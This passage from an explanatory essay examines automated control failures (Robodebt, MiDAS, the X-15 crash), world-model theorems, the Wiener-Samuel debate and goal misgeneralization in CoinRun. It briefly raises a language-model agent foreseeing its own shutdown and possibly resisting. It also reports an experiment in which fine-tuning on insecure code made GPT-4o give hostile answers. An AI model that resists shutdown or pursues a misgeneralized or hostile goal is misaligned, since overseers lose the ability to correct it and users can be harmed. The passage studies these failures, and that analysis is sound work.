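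Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work. A researcher who wrote an expert report on the scheme explains in The Conversation that it was especially likely to misjudge students, because the academic year and the tax year do not match.

The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. By then it had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

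### Early warnings and a late stop

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy warned it that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes this from the report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that the government set up in 2022. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change.

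Recipients noticed the errors soon after the automated rollout. The Ombudsman received 331 complaints between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an official answer to the Parliament of Australia. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. But the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report.

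| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Claimants' advocates had raised the alarm by July 2015 | Government lawyers had doubts before it began; recipients complained within months of the automated rollout |
| Time to stop | 22 months | More than four years |
| Harm | Tens of thousands of wrong or unsupported fraud findings | $751 million collected unlawfully; severe distress and some deaths |
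| Other copies | Review of about 50,000 cases, mostly after the automatic findings had ended | Refunds from July 2020; further compensation payments expected until 2028 |

Knight Capital's router lost so much money in 45 minutes that the firm could not ignore it, but no single event forced officials to act on Robodebt. The average debt was about $4,100, a serious bill for someone on a low income but a tiny sum in a national budget. The automated debts did not stand out in the department's totals either, because they went to only about 8 percent of the people who received its debt notices in 2016.

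The figures that officials watched also looked normal. About 20 percent of the people the department contacted had no debt, roughly the same as under the old manual process, which Glenn found reassuring. But this figure covered only people who had provided an explanation, so it left out any false debts among those who never replied or who, like Mr. S, accepted the averaged income. The department also received complaints about fewer than 1 percent of its letters. Glenn thought this might be because it had often corrected debts without recording a complaint.

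Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the person accused. Officials using the manual process could ask an employer for missing payslips, but under Robodebt their absence counted in favor of the debt. The reviews went back to 2010–11, although the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep their records for only two years. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms. H received a bill for $5,874.53 because the program had spread her earnings over a full year, although she had left the job in November. Her former employer had changed owners several times, and she could not get the payslips. A debt collector demanded immediate payment before the department reduced the debt to zero.

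The tribunal could correct an individual debt, but its decision did not change the rule that had produced it or correct other debts produced by the same rule. Murphy points out that if the government disagreed with the tribunal, it could have appealed and obtained a court ruling on whether averaging was lawful. It did not appeal, and kept applying the rule to other people. It conceded the point on 27 November 2019, in a test case that one recipient had brought.

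Oversight was weak as well. Glenn's report focused on whether people could understand and use the system, and concluded that the system could calculate debts accurately if people entered the right information. In April 2019, seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on Glenn's recommendations. Beach notes that, according to the Royal Commission, deception involving the Department of Social Services helped produce an Ombudsman's report that the responsible minister then used. The minister's media campaign also discouraged criticism of the scheme.

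The scheme also caused losses that refunds could not reverse. One woman in Glenn's report wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had lost a job because of the stress of disputing her debt, and that she had been having suicidal thoughts. The settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative died and a Robodebt had contributed to the death. It is worth up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from 2021. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

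### A failure of the machine or of the government?

Robodebt arguably does not belong in a record of machine failures, because the program did what officials had designed it to do. Murphy thought in 2021 that the scheme was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy. Documents from the Royal Commission later supported claims that senior officials had known it was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent. The government settled, so no trial tested those claims.

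The objection is right about where the fault began. But the continuum argument also depends on people containing failures once they occur, and in Australia they did not do so for years. Officials could have stopped the program at any time, but they kept it running despite legal advice, complaints and tribunal decisions. The rule was simple, so they did not need to understand a complicated machine to see the problem. Crashes and sudden trading losses are little evidence of whether people will stop a system that gradually harms others, so the aviation and trading cases probably make containment look easier than it is.

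### Alarms for slow failures

In Michigan, a rule that suspended automatic findings once they reached twice the usual yearly total would have stopped MiDAS during 2014, much as a market halt stops trading after a large fall. A similar limit would have been less useful in Australia, where the program was meant to produce a huge rise in notices.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the agency generally not start or continue collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, which would protect people before anyone had established who was right. It also recommended a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. The commission asked the government to consider giving a public body the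 power to audit such systems.

A pause during disputes does not help people who never dispute their debts. One woman in Glenn's report was overseas when the department sent letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. In 2017 Glenn suggested that the department test a sizable sample of its debts, including those of people who had not responded. Such a test can reveal errors that nobody has complained about, because it does not rely on people noticing an error and having the payslips to prove it.

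## Prediction and world models

Robodebt's averaging rule contained a crude model of a person as someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of a job. Other machines use models to predict what will happen next, and some predict the effects of several possible actions before choosing one. A system has a world model if it contains information from which it, or someone studying it, could predict the effects of its actions. A thermostat doesn't seem to have one and a language-model agent might, but machines contained models long before they could learn them, so world models may not mark a difference in kind between language-model agents and earlier machines.

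### Models that designers supply

The anti-aircraft predictor that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build during the war is an early example. A shell takes time to reach its target, so a gunner who aims at an aircraft's present position will miss. Pickering explains that the device was meant to use tracking data to predict where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. If an aircraft flies at 120 meters a second and the shell takes 15 seconds, the gun must aim 1,800 meters ahead. In the terms of the 1943 paper, this is second-order prediction because it involves the paths of both the aircraft and the shell. The 1,800-meter figure is right only if the pilot keeps flying straight, and a pilot under fire has good reason to change course.

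Engineers still use the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement when neither is fully reliable. Suppose a model of an aircraft's motion predicts an altitude of 10,000 feet, with a typical error of 100 feet, and a radar with a typical error of 200 feet measures 10,300. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 100²/(100² + 200²), or 0.2, and estimates the altitude as 10,060 feet. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that for a standard class of linear systems, the best controller treats the filter's estimate as if it were the true state.

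A controller that uses model predictive control also predicts the results of its own actions. It simulates sequences of actions over a limited period and selects the best one. It carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. Suppose a thermostat's setting rises from 55 °F to 65 °F at 6 a.m., and the furnace warms the house by 4 degrees an hour. An ordinary thermostat lights the furnace at 6:00, and the house is too cold until 8:30. A predictive controller given this heating rate can simulate different starting times and find that it must light the furnace by 3:30.

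This controller compares the consequences of its actions, but it depends on the designer's figure for how fast the furnace warms the house. On a very cold night the furnace might add only 3 degrees an hour, leaving the house at 58 °F at 4:30 instead of 59. The controller plans again from the new reading, but the furnace is already fully on and can't make up the lost time.

In all three cases the designer supplies a model of one known system. Patriot's computer also used such a model to predict where a Scud would appear next. When engineers don't know how a system behaves, they can estimate the model's parameters from recorded data, a practice called system identification. Learning a model from data is not new either, though in the classical version an engineer decides beforehand which quantities the model contains.

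### Must every good controller contain a model?

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If this is true, a good thermostat has a model too, so having one does not distinguish AI from older machines.

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of a system, and a good one makes the outcome vary as little as possible. If two responses to the same state lead to different outcomes, a regulator that switches between them makes the outcome less predictable, so it is not the best. If both responses lead to the same outcome, switching does no harm but makes the regulator more complex than necessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore assign one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby counted this assignment as a model.

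The proof supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise the more serious objection that the assignment could give the same response to every state. For example, a fan that runs all day would count as a model of the weather if running it all day were best in any weather.

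The internal model principle of 1976 is more rigorous but applies to a narrower class of controllers. As Ruffini (2025) summarizes it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a linear controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when conditions vary somewhat, must contain a copy of whatever generates them. Minorsky's integral term is an example, because its accumulated total can stay constant, like the push of a steady wind. If waves pushed the ship back and forth every ten seconds, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same rate to cancel them completely. Such a copy models only the disturbance and contains no information about what the rudder does to the ship.

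Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but change the meaning of "model". An observer first chooses which states are good, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C. The regulator succeeds if it and its surroundings can stay within some set of good joint states indefinitely. The observer can then interpret each state of the regulator as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that a logical reasoner with the old belief could not rule out.

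Suppose the household thermostat, which turns the furnace on at 64 °F and off at 66 °F, serves a room that warms by half a degree a minute with the furnace on and cools at the same rate with it off. While the furnace is on, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 64 and 65.5 °F, and while it is off, between 64.5 and 66 °F. These beliefs are almost the same, and neither is a belief that anything is wrong. McCarthy ascribed to his thermostat the beliefs that the room was too cold or too hot. Both interpretations fit because, as Virgo and colleagues stress, the beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices.

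Virgo and colleagues prove that every successful controller has a model, but their requirement for having one is too weak to distinguish one controller from another. Even a doorstop meets it, since its single state carries a single belief that never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. Comparing how much the attributed beliefs change with the evidence would be more useful, but they do not yet offer a way to measure this.

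### What long sequences of goals require

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind require that someone could work out the true effects of an agent's actions from its choices alone. This is a stricter test of whether the agent has a world model than whether an observer can attribute one to it.

The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest one. For example, a cleaning robot has a goal of depth 3 if it must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger.

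The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth *n*, its choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

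The table gives this limit for an action that works half the time (*P* = 0.5).

| Depth of goals, *n* | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the true probability. But at a depth of 1,001, an agent's choices must reflect the probability to within 0.07, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

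The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy door that opens 70 percent of the time. The robot must choose whether to aim for the door opening at most *r* times in ten pushes or more than *r* times, and its first move commits it to one goal. When *r* is 6, "more than six" has a 65 percent chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. When *r* is 7, "at most seven" has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches. The switch at seven out of ten reveals the probability of 0.7 from the robot's choices alone. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse bet if its chance is at least half that of the better one. It might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

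Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the goal depth.

The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If an action has an effect once in a thousand tries, then with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard while acting as if the effect were impossible. This is a serious gap for the study of accidents, because the failures that are hardest to prevent are often rare, like the one on Qantas flight 72.

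### Immediate goals and the thermostat

A second theorem concerns agents that pursue goals only for the next step. Richens and colleagues show that even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. The agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it can do so without estimating how likely success is.

A thermostat is much like this. If the room is at 63 °F and the goal is a warmer room in the next minute, lighting the furnace is the right choice whether it works 60 percent of the time or 99 percent. The same rule suits both cases, so nobody could infer from it how reliable the furnace is or how fast the house warms. The theorems therefore do not require a thermostat to contain a world model, and its success at holding a temperature is not evidence that it has one. By contrast, someone who saw the predictive controller light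 the furnace at 3:30 to make the house 10 degrees warmer by 6:00 could work out that its model used a warming rate of 4 degrees an hour.

### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so its environment contains no irreversible harm. No action can undo a crash or a mistaken missile hit, so the fatal failures of autopilots and air-defense systems fall outside the theorem's scope. The theorem also assumes that probabilities stay fixed, whereas in a market they change as other firms' programs learn. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's choices may encode a world model it never uses to plan.

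The model may also leave out causes. Suppose an action often raises both the pressure in a boiler and the reading on a gauge. An agent can know how likely each combination is without knowing whether the pressure moves the gauge or the gauge moves the pressure. It can still achieve its goals as long as nobody disconnects the gauge. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned the causes too. Adapting to a changed environment, as in the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

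The first theorem also assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For an agent that chooses partly at random, the limit on the error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac{1}{n}, \qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

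where *n* now counts attempts, such as pushes on the door. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, it is about 0.08. The failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would do at least half as well as the best possible agent and reveal nothing.

Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds if the agent sees its surroundings only partly, or not at all. He calls this counterintuitive, but explains that it can happen because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time, so moving at random is enough to make all the attempts. The agent only needs to know which bet to choose at the start, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent would need to know nothing about the world. Adding a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

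In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) tests agents on what they will observe and reaches a more cautious conclusion. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so in general nobody can recover the true probabilities from the agent's choices. But a successful agent must have a memory that distinguishes past events when they make different futures likely. Someone looking for his keys, for instance, has to remember which drawers he has already opened.

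Nayebi also replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a more realistic one about its average performance. This weakens the guarantee. If the average failure rate is 0.1, the limit on the average error never falls below about 0.1, however deep the goals are. In Nayebi's framework, agents need only the knowledge that their tasks test. This principle is useful for interpreting the evidence on language models.

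### Do language models have world models?

Researchers use "world model" in two senses here. One is a representation of how things currently stand, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The other, which Richens and colleagues use, is an ability to predict what each action would do. A system could represent the current state without being able to predict the effects of its actions.

There is good evidence that networks trained to predict sequences can come to represent game states and geographical coordinates, including studies cited in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). Researchers often detect such representations with a probe, a simple program that they train to read, for instance, the state of a board from a network's internal activity. The same review describes these networks as often reactive rather than truly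 predictive. It cites failures to track changing states and to reason through several causal steps, and fragility when a problem's structure changes.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network relies on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests what a network does when it has to learn something new from a little data. The paper compares this with the step from Kepler, who could predict where planets would go, to Newton, whose laws also explained the forces on them.

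Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which should have been enough if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a nonsensical law of gravity. They found different laws for different sets of solar systems.

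In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues randomly label each position 0 or 1, train the network on some examples, and test it on other games. Their first score measures how often the network gives the same output for games that have reached the same position. A network that always outputs 0 would get a perfect 1, so a second score measures how often the network gives different outputs for different positions. The constant network gets 0 on that score, while a network that had learned every label correctly would get about 0.5, because two random labels differ half the time. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tended to group games by which next moves were legal rather than by the whole position.

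Nayebi's principle suggests that the networks had learned what their task tested. Predicting the next move of a game requires only knowing which moves are possible, and two different positions can allow the same moves. This explanation resembles the second theorem of Richens and colleagues, although a network that predicts moves is not an agent pursuing goals.

These results are evidence against assuming that accurate prediction implies a coherent world model, but they are weaker evidence about current language-model agents. The transformer in the orbit experiment was trained only on orbits, while large language models are also trained on physics textbooks. Developers also train language models on tasks with many steps, where knowing the effects of an action is more useful. This makes them more like the agents in the first theorem, but success on long software tasks would at most support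 the claim that they have a model of software, and would be little evidence about their knowledge of chemical plants.

Some researchers get language models to predict consequences explicitly. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to write out what would happen if an agent clicked each of several links. The agent then chooses one. WebDreamer did substantially better on web tasks than agents that only reacted to each page. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) cites several related methods and concludes that predicting future observations can improve an agent's decisions.

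The survey also reports that accuracy falls substantially as predictions extend further ahead. If a model predicted each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row right about 60 percent of the time and fifty steps about 8 percent. An agent can limit this problem as a predictive controller does, by taking one step, looking at the result and predicting again. That doesn't help if the first step can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

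Better predictions may not always lead to better decisions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests eleven language models in simulated worlds with several agents and examines their predictions and decisions separately. It includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which its designers ran on 190 decision points, a tenth of the full set.

### Where the boundary falls

A machine that pursues only immediate goals, such as a thermostat, needs no world model. Once a machine must carry out sequences of steps toward many different goals, it needs some knowledge of what its actions do. The longer the sequences and the higher the machine's success rate, the more accurate this knowledge must be.

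Having a world model is a poor candidate for what makes modern AI different in kind from older machines. A controller that runs a simulation to decide when to light a furnace has a world model, as does a language-model agent that predicts the result of a click. A small learned program, however, might end up with only a thermostat's rule and no world model.

Where the model comes from makes a larger practical difference. When Patriot's predictions went wrong, engineers could trace the error to the clock because people had written the calculation. Nobody wrote a language model's knowledge of the world, so someone has to extract it. Richens and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will help people check the plans of capable agents. But according to Nayebi, the number of goals these methods require grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions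 and *n* = 100, they require about 200,000 goals, and a computer with a web browser has far more than 20 states.

A system's decisions also depend on what its model includes. The predictive furnace controller simulates only temperatures, so it can't take into account that its owner might switch it off. A language-model agent has learned from text in which people often switch machines off, so it may be able to predict when its user would do so. Kenton and colleagues found that a capable agent will generally take an override into account, but this applies only if the agent can foresee the override.

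## Set points, adaptive controllers and learned goals

An agent that can foresee its owner switching it off may resist, cooperate or do nothing, depending on its goal. Anyone can read a thermostat's goal from the dial. With other machines, people have specified less of the goal in advance and left more of it to be determined during operation or training.

| Rung | Example | What people wrote | What the machine or its training settled |
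|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed law | Household thermostat | The set point and the control law | Only the output at each moment |
| Self-adjusting law | Ashby's homeostat, the X-15's flight controller | The goal and a procedure for changing the settings | The settings |
| Learned policy | A trading program that learns from its profits | A reward and a learning procedure | The policy |
| Inferred goal | Language-model agent | Training data, rewards and instructions | The policy, and whatever aim best explains it |

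Engineers who train a program know what they rewarded, but the program may learn to pursue something else. They therefore often have to infer its goal from its behavior.

### The homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, who co-wrote the good regulator theorem, built a machine called the homeostat that could replace a control law that wasn't working. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the center, and these currents push the other magnets. Depending on the connections between the units, all four magnets either return to the center after a disturbance or swing away faster and faster.

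Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which determine the direction and strength of an incoming current. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the center, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves from position to position until the magnet comes back. A setting lasts as long as it keeps the magnets short of that angle, and nothing in the machine calculates which setting would be better.

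In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection, so that its corrections pushed the magnet outward. The magnet kept moving outward, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. He reversed the connection again. This time three settings failed before a fourth worked.

Ashby compared this with an autopilot connected backward to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft. An ordinary autopilot would increase a small roll until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat would also increase the roll, but only until it became large enough to trigger a change of settings. Ashby concluded, too optimistically, that such a pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". If one setting in ten is stable and the machine tries them at random, it needs ten attempts on average, so the aircraft has to survive an average of nine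 bad ones. When he applied his idea to animals, Ashby recognized that their behavior must start to change before a vital quantity reaches a fatal level.

The advantage is that people have to specify less. Ashby estimated that a designer would have to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly to stabilize an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables, whereas a machine built on his principle would need about six specifications.

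Another test showed a drawback. Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they could move only together. This made the machine unstable, and the switches searched until they found settings that worked. When he removed the fiber, the machine became unstable again. The new settings had depended on the fiber, although nobody had intended this dependence and nothing in the machine represented it.

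The homeostat's goal is still easy to find despite the random search. Ashby built the relay to close at about 45 degrees, and an engineer who wanted the magnets to stay closer to the center could make it close at 20.

### The fatal flight of the X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from fairly dense air to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces could turn it sharply in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of its flight, so no single control gain suited the whole flight.

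The step-by-step controller from the earlier example shows the problem. If one unit of correction has an effect *b*, each step with an up-to-date reading multiplies the error by 1 − *Kb* instead of 1 − *K*, so the error shrinks only if *Kb* is between 0 and 2. In thin air *b* might be 0.1, and a gain of *K* = 10 would remove the whole error in one step. If *b* rises to 0.3 as the aircraft descends, the same gain multiplies the error by −2 at every step. The controller has to bring *K* below about 6.7 before these swings grow too large.

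Pilots chose the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third had a controller, the MH-96, that changed them automatically. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second.

One minute after a B-52 bomber released the aircraft, when it was at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in its wingtip began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and later the loss of two dampers. A member of the ground team noticed that Adams was having trouble with the controls, but the flight controller kept telling him that he was in good shape. Meanwhile, the nose was drifting to the right. One of Adams's instruments had two modes, and his responses suggest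 that he thought it was in its usual mode when it was in the other.

Near the top of the flight, Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at that point, but the evidence indicates he forgot. Less than a minute later the aircraft went into a spin. It came out after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

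Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from these oscillations, so the self-adjusting controller destroyed the aircraft, although the electrical disturbance started the accident. Nobody had tested the experiment's equipment for flight conditions because it did not count as critical. They also think that Adams could very likely have recovered if the ground team had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillations. As on later airliners, the off switch was of little use because the pilot was very busy and probably did not know what was wrong.

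Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to produce these oscillations when its gain was at or near the maximum. After the crash, they could plot how the gains had changed during the flight. The controller had set the gains itself, but each was still a single number that people could record and interpret.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That count is hard to interpret without the number of flights such vehicles have made. The third X-15 was on its 65th. According to Orr and VanZwieten, strict flight certification rules out many adaptive designs for high-risk aerospace vehicles, because engineers either cannot carry out the stability analysis on a complex model or cannot reconcile it with the classical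 requirements. The low number of fatal accidents therefore partly reflects caution about using adaptive control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky note that the X-15 program as a whole is largely considered a success.

### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960 some programs were adjusting more than a gain. That May, *Science* published a warning about them by Norbert Wiener, a co-author of the 1943 paper about purpose. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) used IBM's checkers program as its main example. Such a program scores each possible move on a few factors, multiplies each score by a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. It also revises the weights by checking which ones would have fitted the games it won.

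Suppose a program gives a weight of 4 to captured pieces and 1 to freedom of movement. A move that captures one piece but loses three units of freedom scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the program chooses it over a neutral move that scores 0. If the record of past games lowers the first weight to 2, the same capture scores −1 and the program chooses the neutral move instead. The games thus determine the weights of factors that the programmer chose. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such programs could beat the people who had programmed them, and he concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

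Norbert Wiener's best-known warning concerned machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene. He wrote that before starting one, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A machine trained on a war game might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival if the rules did not reflect what the country really wanted.

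Another of Wiener's examples does not involve great speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have turned the factory off on any day of those six months. Wiener compared this kind of failure to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient cannot stand, even if his muscles are healthy, because he does not sense the position of his body. Control requires information as well as the power to act. Robodebt fits this part of his argument, though officials in that case had much of the information and still did not act on it.

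Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in the same journal in September. In the part of the reply reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those using the programmer's rules.

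Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines came from human "stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will. He thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified.

The two men disagreed less than it appears, because Samuel's central claim has two possible meanings. The first is that a machine's output follows from its program and its inputs. This is true of the thermostat, and also of a language model if its trained numbers count as part of the program and any random choices count as inputs. The second is that a machine produces only what its programmer intended or foresaw. This is false even for fixed control laws. The controller with readings one step old produced growing swings, although its designer had supplied every part of it.

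Wiener's warning also applies to machines with a fixed control law. The thermostat on the wall shared with the ovens kept the temperature it measured at the set point but left the study cold.

Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes the self-adjusting homeostat well. Ashby wanted stable magnets, and the settings served that purpose although he did not pick them. The MH-96 is harder to fit to this description. Nobody intended it to shake an aircraft apart, but its oscillations were a known tendency of the design, so they were hardly a random malfunction. The MH-96 also shows that whether a machine has a will matters less than Samuel thought, since people can regard it as dangerous without believing that it had one.

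Samuel's description still fits many learned policies. The speculators that learned to collude in the trading simulations traded cautiously to earn the profit their designers had rewarded. Wiener could point out that rewarding only profit leaves out the fairness of the market. In these cases, though, both men could assume that the machine pursues the purpose people gave it.

### Goal misgeneralization

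That assumption can fail. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it later works in conditions unlike its training. He cites experiments that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, which are now a standard demonstration of this.

One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin. When the experimenters then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

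This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system's skills carry over to new conditions but the goal its designers meant it to learn does not. It differs from ordinary incompetence because an agent that had failed to learn the game would have fallen into a pit. It also differs from a badly written goal because the designers rewarded the right thing.

In every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" required the same run and earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish between the two aims. Another ten thousand levels of the same kind would have given the agent more practice without showing which aim it was acquiring. A single level with the coin near the start can distinguish them. Even then, "reach the end" and "keep moving right" may still fit the agent's behavior equally well, and someone has to design another level to separate those.

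Ashby's glass fiber had a similar effect on a much simpler machine. In both cases, the machine came to depend on something that stayed constant while it adapted, and the fault appeared only when someone removed that constant. But the homeostat kept the goal Ashby had given it, and only its settings stopped working. Once the relay detected the swinging magnets, the machine began searching for new settings. The CoinRun agent had no similar mechanism to restart learning when it missed a coin. Its training was over, and judged by the goal its behavior suggested, it was doing well.

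Both sides of the 1960 exchange need revision after CoinRun. Samuel could say, correctly as a matter of cause and effect, that the experimenters put the aim in by choosing levels that always ended with a coin. But running past the coin was neither their intention nor a means to it, so his "subsidiary intentions" do not cover this case. His claim is no longer reassuring if "put in" includes what people supply without noticing.

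Wiener's advice is also incomplete here. The experimenters wrote down the purpose they wanted, so checking it more carefully would have found nothing wrong. Even a thermostat can be given a set point that differs from what people want, but only a machine whose goal comes from training can also learn a goal that differs from the one people wrote down.

Experiments on language models have also produced behavior that nobody asked for, though the aim behind it is less clear. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a request for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed in both versions, so the context must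 have shaped what the model learned.

The 20 percent rate applies to selected questions, not to ordinary conversations. It is also unclear what goal the model learned. It might have learned to harm users, or to imitate the kind of person who would secretly write bad code, but neither was apparent in four out of five answers, whereas a working thermostat pursues its set point consistently.

### Is the goal in the machine or in the description?

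One can object that a "learned goal" is only an interpretation. The CoinRun agent contains a large set of numbers, and people watching it say it "wants" to reach the end. Jonas similarly denied that the torpedo had a goal of its own. Levine thinks this view is right for calculators and compilers, but less and less useful for AI agents.

A theorem about choices between gambles gives the objection some support. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions, it behaves as if it were maximizing the average of some numerical score. The theorem does not imply that the score exists anywhere inside the agent.

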